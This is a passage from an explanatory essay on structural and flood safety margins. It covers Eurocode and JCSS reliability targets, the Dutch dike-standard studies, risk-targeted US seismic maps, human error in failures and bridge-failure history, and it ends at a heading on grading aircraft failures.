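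The two steel rods show that this is plausible. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 increases the required safety factor of the balcony rod from 2.48 to 2.75, or 11 per cent, and that of the tank rod from 1.77 to 1.94, or 9 per cent. Lowering β to 3.3 reduces the two factors by 10 and 8 per cent. As with the dikes, a small increase in the safety factor makes failure much less likely because the tails are thin. A uniform multiplier of 1.1 would reduce the probability of failure much less for a load with a heavy tail, which may be why the new earthquake rules use larger steps.

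Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, lists the same three targets for the first-generation code. He says the central value of 3.8 comes from calibration against earlier codes, and only the steps up and down from it reflect economics and human safety.

Formichi's *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025) notes that national authorities can choose other values. The draft's numbers may also have changed since 2020, because a later draft amendment, SIST's *Eurocode* (2025), lists revisions to the clauses on reliability targets. British engineers will have to use the first-generation code for some time yet, since BSI's *Eurocode* (2023) gives its withdrawal date as 30 March 2028.

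### When safety is cheap or expensive

The optimal flood probability depends on both the cost of building and the damage a flood would cause. If an extra metre of dike costs ten times as much, the optimal probability is ten times higher. Vrouwenvelder derives the same kind of formula for buildings. In it, the cost of safety and the cost of failure have equal and opposite effects on the optimal failure probability. The three Eurocode classes reflect only the consequences of failure, although the draft tells authorities to consider the cost of reducing the risk when they choose a level of reliability.

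JCSS's *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code, includes both. Its table gives the target β for one year:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The failure of a farm building or mast typically has minor consequences, that of an office or apartment block moderate ones, and that of a hospital, theatre or major bridge large ones. A mast that is cheap to strengthen has a target of 4.2, while a hospital that is very expensive to strengthen has a target of 3.7. The hospital's target is lower, even though its failure would be far worse, because each improvement in its safety costs much more.

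These values can't be compared directly with the Eurocode's 50-year targets. If failures in different years were independent, a β of 3.8 over 50 years would correspond to about 4.7 over one year. But failures are partly linked, because a beam that is weak this year will be weak next year too, so the equivalent one-year value is lower.

JCSS advises a lower reliability target when the load or the resistance is very uncertain, with a coefficient of variation above 40 per cent, as is common for earthquakes and accidents. A lower target can still require more margin, as the dike formula shows. If B doubles from 0.33 m to 0.66 m, the optimal height rises from 5.83 m to 9.23 m, yet the optimal flood probability also doubles, to about 16 in a million, because lowering it further would cost more than the damage it would prevent. Where both coefficients of variation are below 10 per cent, extra reliability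 costs little and JCSS recommends a higher target.

Several other JCSS rules follow from the same balance. Existing buildings should usually have lower targets, because strengthening them costs more than adding steel at the design stage. Structures meant to last less than about ten years should usually have lower targets too. A part that would break without warning needs a higher target than one that would sag first, because people would have no time to leave.

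### When the consequences are extreme

JCSS assigns consequence classes by adding the direct cost of failure to the cost of construction and dividing the total by the cost of construction. The ratio is below about 2 for minor consequences, between 2 and 5 for moderate ones and between 5 and 10 for large ones. A ratio above 10 means that a failure would cost more than nine times as much as the structure. If the loss is also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis instead of a higher target, and the analysis may show that the structure shouldn't be built.

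The new Eurocode has a similar limit. Its ordinary design rules do not entirely cover CC4, the class it adds above CC3 for the most extreme consequences. In exceptional cases, the draft allows engineers to minimise the sum of all costs and economic risks, much as van Dantzig did, as long as the protection of human life is consistent with society's preferences.

The dike formula gives an answer for any amount of damage. Even damage a thousand times greater would add only 2.3 m to the South Holland dikes. We stop at a ratio of 10 because van Dantzig himself doubted that such sums were meaningful for extreme losses. If a flood took so much land that the country could no longer afford to reclaim it, the loss would jump, and beyond some point it would threaten the nation's existence. He could estimate neither the probability of such a flood nor its cost. He also questioned whether the expected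 damage, which is an average, was a suitable guide for a disaster with few comparable cases to average over.

The formula also compares only dikes of different heights, and doesn't cover whether to build one at all. A dike protects people from an existing danger, whereas a new dam creates a danger that its owner could avoid by not building it. Part of that danger may come from mistakes that extra concrete would not correct, and the expected loss from these mistakes grows in direct proportion to the damage a failure would cause.

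Eijgenraam extends the question to land that people already occupy. Each metre added to a dike costs more than the last, because a higher dike needs a broader base. If these costs grow faster than the wealth the dike protects, he recommends that the government seriously consider abandoning the area. For Central Holland, he calculates that economic growth of 0.4 per cent a year is enough to keep the dikes affordable. For two areas that are more exposed, the required growth could be as high as 1.85 per cent a year if the sea rises quickly.

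## Should one margin apply everywhere, or should it vary from case to case?

Van Dantzig calculated the best dike height for one region. A country with dozens of such regions needs a standard for each. As the wealth behind the dikes grows, its government can tighten every standard by the same factor or recalculate each one separately. A Dutch state committee recommended the uniform factor in 2008, but the government eventually chose to recalculate each standard.

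### The Dutch tenfold proposal

Dutch law sets a flood standard for each of 53 large dike rings, areas completely surrounded by dikes, dunes or high ground. In 2008 the standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 per year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in the crowded west. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) explains that little local calculation had gone into these differences. After the 1953 flood, the government's advisers compared costs and benefits only for Central Holland. They set the other coastal standards by comparing the damage a flood would do in each area, and ignored the cost of the dikes. For the rivers, a committee in 1993 considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had done so much environmental damage.

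The 2008 committee wanted every standard to be at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. The population had almost doubled since 1953 and the economy had grown fivefold, so a flood would do far more harm, which is a sound reason for more protection under van Dantzig's formula. But multiplying every standard by the same number makes sense only if the old standards were right relative to one another, and the committee had not compared costs with benefits.

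*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) describes the study that the government used to settle the matter. Engineers divided the country's main dikes into 652 sections of about 5 km and estimated the cost of raising each one by 20 different amounts. They simulated more than 600 floods to see how deep the water would get. Researchers also surveyed people living behind the dikes and valued each life at 6 to 7 million euros, more than twice the figure for road accidents.

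Three of Kind's results show why a uniform increase fitted so badly:

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 (billion euros) | Cost of cutting flood probability tenfold (million euros) | Damage divided by cost | Optimal standard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | 75.1 | 348 | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | 70.8 | 850 | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | 6.6 | 35 | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in the Betuwe, a large area between the rivers, would do more than ten times as much damage as one in Zutphen. Yet Zutphen should have a flood protection standard about three times stricter, because its dikes are so much cheaper to raise.

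The study found that stricter standards were worthwhile in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, the southern part of the Flevoland polder with the fast-growing city of Almere, and some dike rings near Rotterdam. Raising the standards there would cost 3.7 billion euros, about 7.8 billion less than the committee's tenfold plan. It would reduce the country's expected flood damage from about 300 million euros a year to about 100 million in 2017. Every investment in these regions would return at least 5.5 per cent in its first year, while the rest of the committee's plan would return about 1 per cent on average.

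The old standards had also put the strictest protection in the wrong places. Officials had assumed that flood damage depends on how far the land lies below sea level, which made the coast look most exposed. The simulations showed that the depth of the flood water matters more. Along the big rivers the water can reach 4 or 5 metres, while coastal floods are usually shallower and spread less far. A tenfold increase in the standards would have kept this mistake and cost more money.

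In May 2012 the responsible minister told parliament that only the three regions needed stricter standards, and in November the chairman of the 2008 committee agreed. Critics had argued that technical calculations should carry less weight, or that the risk of death should determine the standards. The government partly met their demands by asking for a minimum level of protection everywhere within a dike ring. The standards that became law in 2017 also take account of the risk to individuals and the risk of many deaths at once.

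The individual estimates are rough. For an area with a calculated standard of 1 in 2,000, the 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Kind also warns that the old legal standards referred to water levels, while his results refer to floods. He estimates that the chance of a flood was two to five times the figure in the legal standards, partly because water can wash sand out from under a dike. An area whose legal standard was adequate could therefore still need stronger dikes.

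### Keeping a local margin up to date

A standard that fits its area when parliament passes it may not fit 20 years later. Den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025), in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, point out that Dutch law keeps the 2017 standards constant even though the economic optimum moves with growth and climate change. They calculate that the best interval between reinforcements of a dike averages about 38 years but is less than 20 for some dikes.

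The standards also don't depend on how a dike is built. A breach in a dike with a clay core develops more slowly and stays narrower than one in a sand dike, so less water gets in. At Grebbe on the Rhine, the researchers put the flood damage at 25 billion euros behind a sand dike and 20 billion behind a clay one. Clay also costs more per extra metre. Together, these differences raise the optimal flood probability from about 0.9 in a million per year for sand to 1.2 for clay. Under a fixed standard, a dike manager has no reason to consider this and will choose the cheapest dike that meets the required probability.

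The proposed remedy is a correction factor that adjusts the legal standard to the cost and flood damage of the dike an engineer plans to build. The researchers derived it from an extended version of van Dantzig's formula. For 73 dike segments, the extended formula's results differed from Kind's much more laborious calculations by only about 5 per cent on average. The method is still a research proposal, and it would apply only where economics sets the standard, not where limits on the risk of death are stricter.

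### Uniform shaking, uneven collapse

In the United States, a uniform rule for earthquakes led to uneven safety. From 1997, the design maps for most of the country showed the level of shaking that has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which corresponds to about once in 2,500 years. Engineers designed buildings for two-thirds of this level, because they judged that an ordinary building could withstand at least 1.5 times its design shaking before it collapsed. A building designed this way should therefore just survive the shaking on the map.

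The risk would be 2 per cent everywhere if every building collapsed at exactly the mapped shaking. But nobody knows exactly how much shaking a building can take, because two earthquakes of the same nominal strength can affect it differently and the quality of construction varies. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) estimate in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* that a building designed to the code has about a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at the mapped shaking. They assume that its capacity is lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm. On these figures, half of all such buildings could survive nearly 2.8 times the mapped shaking, while the weakest would collapse well below the mapped level.

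The risk therefore also depends on how often weaker and stronger shaking occur, which the map does not show. Seismologists describe this with a hazard curve, which gives the chance of exceeding each level of shaking. Suppose engineers in two towns follow the same map, which gives both towns a value of 1 g, the acceleration of gravity. Shaking above 0.5 g has a 10 per cent chance in 50 years in the first town and a 4 per cent chance in the second. If half the buildings in each town collapse when shaking exceeds 0.5 g and the other half never collapse, the average risk of collapse over 50 years is 5 per cent in the first town and 2 per cent in the second.

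The full calculation does this for every possible capacity c. Let H(c) be the yearly chance that the shaking exceeds c, and f(c) the probability density of the building's capacity. Then

yearly collapse probability = ∫ H(c) × f(c) dc

Luco and colleagues applied this to low, stiff buildings at a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and another near Memphis. The mapped values were similar, 1.38 g and 1.29 g, but the collapse risk over 50 years was 1.1 per cent in the Bay Area and 0.7 per cent near Memphis. Elsewhere in the country, some sites had almost four times the risk of others.

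Luco and colleagues chose a collapse risk of 1 per cent in 50 years and worked backwards to the shaking that engineers should design for. This raised the Bay Area value by 4 per cent to 1.44 g and lowered the Memphis value by 19 per cent to 1.04 g. The largest cuts, up to about 30 per cent, were in the seismic zone around New Madrid in the Mississippi valley, near Charleston in South Carolina, and on the Oregon coast. Almost everywhere else, the values changed by less than 15 per cent. They proposed the change for a 2009 update of the national recommendations, and American seismic provisions have since adopted collapse-risk targets.

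The new target was roughly the average risk under the old maps in the western states, so the change mostly allowed weaker buildings in the east rather than requiring stronger ones in the west. In Memphis the risk rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent, and a resident might object to that. The justification is that the lower risk had been an unintended result of the hazard curve, and local builders had been paying for it.

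The American and Dutch approaches both produce local margins. The Americans varied the design load to make the chance of failure equal, while the Dutch let that chance vary with damage and cost.

Near known active faults, the map makers capped the design value at the level of shaking they expected from the typical large earthquake on the fault. They did not use the 2 per cent rule there because shaking that rare would have been far stronger. In some places the cap reduced the design value to as little as 40 per cent of what the rule would have required.

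These caps leave people in coastal California with a higher collapse risk than people elsewhere, according to Stewart, Luco and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions*. The caps are also hard to maintain because newer earthquake models make it difficult to define a typical earthquake for each fault. The researchers describe two ways to phase them out, by raising the acceptable collapse risk either slightly across the whole country or only near California's most active faults. Either change would make the hidden exception explicit, but the 2020 national recommendations adopted neither.

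### Margins that shrink as knowledge grows

Local margins can also depend on how well engineers know a particular site. Soil, for example, can change within a few metres and isn't made to a specification. According to CSA Group, the 2014 edition of the Canadian bridge code introduced a resistance factor for foundations that varies with how well engineers understand the ground and how good their model of it is. Engineers multiply the estimated strength of the ground by this factor and by a separate consequence factor, which adjusts the target reliability to the harm a failure would do. CSA Group's *Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code* (2025) keeps this arrangement.

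Suppose that drilling more boreholes reduces the coefficient of variation of a foundation's estimated resistance from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. If the load has a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent and both distributions are lognormal, a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 requires a safety factor of about 2.7 before the extra drilling and 1.75 after it. The owner can then decide whether the boreholes cost less than the concrete they save. *Reliability-Based Geotechnical Design*, a lecture announcement from the Australian Geomechanics Society, also argues that more investigation should allow a cheaper design, as long as the chance of failure stays acceptable. The saving isn't certain, because the extra boreholes may reveal weak soil.

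Engineers can test such resistance factors on simulated ground, a method described in slides from VGS (2015). A computer generates soil whose strength varies randomly from place to place. The engineers sample it at a few points, as a drilling crew would, and design a foundation from the samples. Then they check whether the foundation fails in the complete simulated soil, which a real crew never sees. They repeat this many times, and if too many foundations fail, they lower the resistance factor and start again. In the slides' examples, the acceptable failure probability is 1 in 100 where the consequences are low and 1 in 10,000 where they are high.

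Engineers can measure more once a structure exists. They can check a bridge's dimensions, test its steel and look for cracks, and they know some of the loads it has already carried. Suppose a batch of old rods has an average strength of 20 kN and a standard deviation of 4 kN. About 1 in 10 would break under a load of 15 kN, but a rod that has already carried 15 kN would not, unless it has corroded since. For bridges already in service, the Canadian code includes an optional method that uses load and strength data from the bridge being assessed.

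Codes also lower the margins of existing structures for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder (2010), in *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads*, derived these values for Dutch highway bridges:

| Decision | Target β | Partial factor for traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new bridge | 4.3 | 1.50 |
| Repair an existing bridge | 3.8 | 1.30 |
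| Declare a bridge unfit for use | 3.3 | 1.25 |

They list measurement as one way an existing bridge differs from a new one but, like JCSS, justify the lower targets mainly by cost. An engineer who sees a factor of 1.25 should not assume that inspections have made up for the smaller margin, because people on the bridge may face a higher risk.

Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder let the margin vary locally but set a uniform minimum, as the Dutch flood standards do. On economic grounds alone, a highway bridge could stay open until its β fell below 2.8. But they also require that nobody who uses a structure regularly should face more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in its failure, and this raises the limit to 3.3.

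### One factor for aircraft

Aircraft designers have kept a much more uniform margin. The old Air Corps factor of 1.5 is still the general rule for airliners, whatever their size or route, but American airworthiness rules add special factors for castings, hinges and the fittings that join parts. A fitting whose strength has not been proved by test needs a further factor of at least 1.15, for a total of about 1.73. NASA's factors for spacecraft also depend on testing. Most of these exceptions fall into a few fixed categories, so engineers rarely have to calculate a new factor for each part.

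A single margin is simple to apply, so thousands of engineers at many companies can design parts for the same aircraft without first agreeing on how variable each load is. A single margin is also easy to check. A test crew can load a wing to 1.5 times the largest load expected in service and see whether it holds for the required three seconds. No comparable test could show that a wing has a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, because the crew would have to test far too many wings.

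A single fixed factor is also hard for manufacturers to negotiate down. A lower factor would make their aircraft lighter, so they have a strong incentive to claim that the loads are unusually well understood. If the margin depended on such claims, the regulator would have to judge each one, often using the manufacturer's own data.

A single margin makes reliability uneven, as with the tank and balcony rods. But the aircraft rule partly adapts to each case, because engineers calculate the largest expected load separately for each aircraft and derive each material's strength from statistics on that material. They then apply the factor of 1.5 on top of these estimates. Much of the remaining risk that the factor has to cover comes from surprises, and engineers may have no reliable way to tell which part of an aircraft will have more of them.

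### The cost of misjudging a case

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the quality of local estimates. Suppose builders must protect many sites with the same average load. Half the sites are calm, with a standard deviation of 1 unit of load, and half are rough, with a standard deviation of 3. The loads are normally distributed, the structures' strength is known exactly, and each unit of margin above the average load takes the same amount of material.

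To keep its chance of failure at 0.1 per cent, a site needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. That is 3.09 units at a calm site and 9.27 at a rough one, or 6.18 on average. If the builders use the same amount of material to give every site a margin of 6.18 units, the calm sites will almost never fail, but the rough ones will have a margin of only 2.06 standard deviations and a failure chance of about 2 per cent. The average failure chance is then about 1 per cent, ten times the chance when each site has its own margin.

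Now suppose the builders have to estimate each standard deviation, and each estimate is equally likely to be twice or half the true value. Half the sites get twice the margin they need, and the other half get half of what they need. The average margin rises by 25 per cent, because doubling a margin adds more material than halving it saves. Yet about 6 per cent of the sites with too little margin fail, which is about 3 per cent of all sites.

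| Method | Average margin | Average failure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Local margins, exact estimates | 6.18 | 0.1% |
| Uniform margin | 6.18 | 1.0% |
| Local margins, estimates wrong by a factor of two | 7.73 | 3.1% |

The builders with poor local estimates use more material than those with a uniform margin and have three times as many failures. An overestimate at one site does not offset an underestimate at another.

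If both methods are limited to an average of 6.18 units, they give the same number of failures when the estimates are wrong by a factor of about 1.4. When the error is smaller, local margins give fewer failures.

Builders who know that their estimates are poor can add a reserve to every local margin, but they would then need an average margin of 14.4 to bring the average failure chance back to 0.1 per cent. A uniform margin of 8.6 would achieve the same result.

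The result reverses if the rough sites are rarer and much rougher. Suppose only one site in ten is rough, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3. To keep the average failure chance at 0.1 per cent, a uniform margin would have to be 23.3, so every calm site would get a margin meant for the few rough ones. Local margins would need to average only 13.7, even with estimates off by a factor of two.

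As a rule of thumb, local margins work better than a uniform one when cases differ by more than the error in judging them. More exactly, the builders should look at the cases that need most protection and compare how badly a uniform margin would fit them with how badly margins based on the builders' own estimates would. In the first example, the uniform margin gave the rough sites two-thirds of what they needed, while an underestimate gave a site only half.

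The Dutch dike rings seem to meet this condition. Most of the optimal standards lie between 1 in 500 and 1 in 13,700, a factor of 27, while the 80 per cent confidence interval for a single area spans a factor of about five. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all areas together. If the economy grows more slowly than expected, for instance, every area will need less protection, but mostly the same areas will need the most. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues found that the ratios between the areas' standards stayed stable when they allowed for these large uncertainties.

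The earthquake maps benefit from a similar effect. Luco and colleagues used one distribution of building capacity relative to the mapped shaking for the whole country, rather than estimating each building's capacity, and let only the hazard curve vary from place to place. When they changed the distribution's assumed spread from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1.0, the maps stayed much the same overall.

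## Which failures does a margin not prevent?

A margin, whether uniform or local, protects a structure only against failures that depend on the variable it is measured in. Extra height keeps a river from flowing over a dike but does little to stop water from seeping underneath. Dutch engineers designed many river dikes for a water level that the river should exceed only once in 1,250 years on average, and they expected failures to be rarer still. TU Delft reports that when engineers later analysed the risk for every dike ring in the country, they often estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 100 per year. That is more than twelve times the chance of exceeding the design water level, while Kind's more general estimate is two to five times.

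The difference came from failures in the ground. When a river is high, its pressure drives water through the sand under the dike. If the flow is strong enough, the water comes up on the other side and carries sand with it. The erosion works back towards the river until it forms a channel under the dike. The dike can then sink or break while the water is still well below the top.

Suppose a dike has a 1 in 1,250 chance per year of overtopping and a 1 in 100 chance of failing in the ground. If the two chances add up, the total is 1.08 per cent. Raising the dike until overtopping is ten times rarer would reduce the total only to about 1.01 per cent. Making ground failure ten times rarer, with no extra height, would reduce it to 0.18 per cent.

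These findings were part of the reason for the new Dutch standards of 2017, which set an allowable probability of flooding instead of a design water level. Engineers now have to count ground failure as well as overtopping, so extra height can't make up for weak ground in the safety assessment.

The new calculation still covers only the failure modes that engineers know about and include. Similarly, in building design, engineers who use partial factors check single elements for a set of well-defined failure modes and typically don't analyse the structure as a whole (Teichgräber, 2024, *On the edge of structural code development*).

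### Human error

In the winter of 2003, four main roof trusses of an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, collapsed two weeks after the hall opened. The roof carried about 50 kg of snow per square metre, a quarter of the design load. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that the failure began in a joint where the manufacturer had fitted only 7 of the 33 dowels. If the strength of such a joint is proportional to the number of dowels, this one had about a fifth of its intended strength and could have carried its full design load only if the original safety factor had been nearly 5.

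Most structural failures seem to involve mistakes of some kind. In the best-known survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), Matousek and Schneider collected 800 cases of damage. For 723 of them, they recorded how designers and builders had dealt with the influence that set off the damage. The designers and builders had not considered it in 26 per cent of these cases, had treated it incorrectly in another 26 per cent, and had not allowed for it sufficiently in 16 per cent. In 22 per cent, they had considered it and accepted the risk.

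Frühwald and colleagues also describe a survey by Walker, who asked whether a larger safety factor could have prevented each failure. He concluded that it could not have done so for 90 per cent of the main causes. In the largest group, 36 per cent, engineers had misjudged the loads or how the structure would behave. Unlucky variation in the loads, which load factors are meant to cover, accounted for none. The 90 per cent figure may be too high, since a larger factor can also make up for moderate errors.

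More recent surveys give similar results. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, combines 741 Dutch cases from a building newspaper, a confidential reporting system and arbitration awards. It attributes about 90 per cent of failures to human error, and traces roughly 35 per cent to the design phase, 30 per cent to construction and 10 per cent to use and maintenance. *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, by Frühwald, attributes about half of the failures to designers and about a quarter to workers on site. The quality and processing of the wood account for only about 11 per cent.

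These percentages are rough. Frühwald and colleagues warn that the people involved often have strong reasons to hide what happened, and that researchers classify errors differently. In the nine surveys they compare, the share of errors made in planning and design ranges from 19 to 55 per cent. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, object that investigators in construction mostly stop once they find a human error, without asking what led people to make it. When part of the roof of a football stadium in Enschede collapsed during construction in 2011, workers had removed temporary bracing and not yet fitted essential connecting bars. The Dutch Safety Board traced this to a tight schedule, unclear responsibilities and too much trust among firms that had built an earlier extension together without trouble.

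The surveys mostly cover structures that failed, so they don't show that safety factors are useless either. If safety factors make collapses from heavy snow or weak steel rare, most of the remaining collapses will have other causes. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, against 741 recorded cases in more than 20 years. The records are far from complete, but most mistakes evidently don't bring a building down, because either somebody corrects them in time or the structure has enough spare strength.

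Committees leave human error out when they set target reliabilities. The JCSS target for an ordinary office building is about one failure in 100,000 per year. JCSS states that its targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error or ignorance. It also assumes that supervisors and quality checks will prevent gross errors. Calgaro, who chaired the committee responsible for the European codes when he wrote *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* (2011), says that partial factors cover small errors but are not intended for gross ones. He admits that the boundary is hard to define.

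### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Engineers can also follow accepted practice, calculate correctly, and still miss a failure mode. In 1940, a wind of 42 miles per hour destroyed the new Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, liked slender bridges. Brady compares it with New York's George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, in *The 30 year failure cycle*. The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio in New York, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000.

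Designers at the time treated wind as a steady push against the side of the bridge, and investigators concluded that the design followed accepted practice. But the deck began to twist, and as it twisted, the wind amplified the motion. Stronger cables would have done little to stop this. The deck needed more stiffness, more weight or a different shape, and designers had been reducing stiffness and weight because they saw no use for them.

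In the 1850s, John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that had failed in the wind and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to his own. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind-driven motion and gradually left out the trusses and stays. Several suspension bridges of the 1930s swayed noticeably, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had potentially destructive oscillations, but Moisseiff either did not know of these warnings or disregarded them. Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with stiffening trusses.

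### Does success lead to failure?

In 1977, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued that this was a pattern. They had examined 143 accidents but concentrated on a few large metal bridges: the Dee in England (1847), the Tay in Scotland (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows, and two bridges with box-shaped steel girders that collapsed in 1970. They said that in early examples of each form, some factor has little effect on strength or stability. That factor becomes decisive as designers build longer and lighter versions, but by then they have forgotten the limits of their method.

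The Dee bridge fits this thesis well. Engineers had built many short bridges from cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties, and the Dee, at almost 100 feet, was the longest. Its beams buckled sideways and twisted. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian who took up the thesis, wrote in American Scientist (2004) that a government inspector had approved the bridge despite disliking the design, because so many similar bridges seemed successful.

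The Tay bridge is a weaker example than the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which failed in a way that its margin did not cover. A larger margin against wind might have saved the Tay bridge, since its designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what it may have been on the night the bridge fell. The court of inquiry also found the bridge badly built and maintained. Petroski notes that none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built.

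Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart and suggested, only as a point for discussion, that each generation of engineers might fail to pass on what it had learned. According to CBS News, they tested the idea by looking for failures around 1970 and found the two box-girder bridges, both under construction. But Calgaro estimates that about one bridge a week fails or collapses during construction somewhere in the world. Although most are much smaller than those two, anyone who searches around a chosen year is likely to find a failure.

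The cycle did no better as a forecast, and the forecast was hard to refute because it could accommodate so many different events. In the early 1990s, Petroski expected the next major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No such bridge collapsed. Instead, he counted two new footbridges as the failure, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much that the authorities closed them within days of opening. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he said in Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse* that this "might still be in the range", but he later argued that it did not fit, because the cause was undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour.

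Even without the cycle, the thesis explains only a small part of bridge failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes 503 failures of bridges that had stood for an average of 52.5 years, so most were not daring new designs. In the newspaper cases that Terwel and colleagues collected, only about 15 per cent of the structures had an unusual design. Sibly's conditions before a disaster are also broad. According to *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), he looked for longer spans, greater slenderness, more confidence in analysis or lower safety factors. Many successful bridges must have met at least one of them.

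But the two footbridges support the narrower claim that a familiar kind of structure can fail in a new way. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footsteps. Designers had ignored this because it hardly mattered on shorter, stiffer footbridges. The new ones naturally swayed at about that frequency, and once they began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The Solferino's designers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, and it still swayed on its opening day. So a long record of success is weak evidence about a new structure whose size or weight falls outside that record.

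### Safeguards besides the margin

A generous safety factor can absorb some unforeseen problems, as Doorn and Hansson argue when they defend factors against purely probabilistic design. Floors and walls in Dutch homes, for example, are usually thicker than their loads require because they must also keep out noise and cold. Terwel and colleagues think this may help explain why homes seem to fail less often than their numbers would suggest. In the newspaper cases, only three residents died in structural failures in 17 years, a risk of about 1 in 90 million per person per year. The Dutch limit for existing buildings is 1 in 100,000. Terwel and colleagues point out that a single rare catastrophe could have changed this figure, but it suggests that real buildings are stronger than the calculations show.

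A safety margin helps only against failures caused by too little strength. Codes and regulations therefore add other safeguards, which differ in how much engineers must know about the failure mode to use them.

Independent checking works best against mistakes that a competent colleague would recognise, such as a missing load or a wrong dimension. Calgaro warns against small design offices in which the same person checks every calculation, because nobody else will notice what that person has misunderstood. But a checker who relies on the same theory as the designer will miss the same problems. For example, a checker who compared the Tacoma Narrows design with the practice of 1940 would have approved it.

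Inspectors can sometimes find damage without knowing its cause. Terwel and colleagues found that physical signs such as cracks or unusual bending preceded the full damage in at least 168 of the 401 newspaper cases. But many cracks are harmless, so inspectors still need to know which ones matter. At a new apartment building in Maastricht, builders noticed cracks in the lowest of five stacked balconies and put a steel support under it, but nobody investigated further. In 2003, the small concrete ridge under the balconies' shared column failed, all five balconies fell and two people died.

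Redundancy, which lets other parts carry the load when one fails, requires less foresight. The Maastricht balconies had none at their lowest support. Calgaro distinguishes strength from robustness, a structure's ability to keep its main functions after damage. A building that depends on a single cantilever beam is not robust, however strong the beam, because an undiscovered kind of fracture could still bring the building down. The Eurocodes therefore require that an explosion, a collision or a human error should not cause damage out of proportion to the event. An engineer can remove a column from the calculation and see whether the rest stands, without having to predict what might destroy the column.

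Redundancy is much less useful when one cause can affect every part. Suppose two steel hangers can each carry a load alone, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious defect. If the defects are unrelated, the chance that both hangers are defective is 1 in 10,000. If the defects come from the same error in a drawing, that chance is 1 in 100, as if there were only one hanger. The faulty joints in Jyväskylä also had a shared cause, a manufacturing error, and four trusses fell.

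Engineers can also choose materials and details that bend or crack visibly before they break, and Calgaro advises against brittle parts for this reason. Such a warning helps even before anyone knows what is wrong. When large cracks appeared in a concrete deck at the Bos en Lommer plaza in Amsterdam, the authorities evacuated the shops, homes and offices next to it. Investigators then found serious flaws in the deck and in the adjoining building, and the damage was only financial.

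## How do regulators grade duties by risk class, and who assigns the class?

Redundancy, inspections and independent checks cost money, so regulators don't demand the same amount of them everywhere. They usually sort products and activities into risk classes by the harm a failure could do, and assign each class a fixed set of duties. Buildings are sorted this way into consequence classes, but moving up one class changes the design load by only about 10 per cent. In other fields, one step can decide whether a manufacturer has to install a second sensor.

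A margin calculated from the stakes changes smoothly. Under van Dantzig's formula, for example, twice the damage halves the acceptable flood probability. American rules for airliners change the limit in steps instead. An equipment failure that would kill one passenger is allowed to happen about once in 10 million flight hours. If it would kill two, the limit drops to once in a billion hours, and the manufacturer must also show that no single fault could cause it. The limit is the same for a failure that would kill 300.

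Classes let a company look up its duties before it starts designing, and they let an inspector check that the company met them without working out the stakes again. But a mistake about the class can have larger consequences than a mistake in a continuous estimate. A Dutch engineer who overestimates flood damage by 10 per cent makes a dike about 3 cm too high, whereas an engineer who puts an aircraft failure one class too low may allow it to happen a hundred times too often. A company whose product lies near a boundary can also save a lot of money by arguing for the lower class, so it matters who assigns the class.

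### How engineers grade aircraft failures

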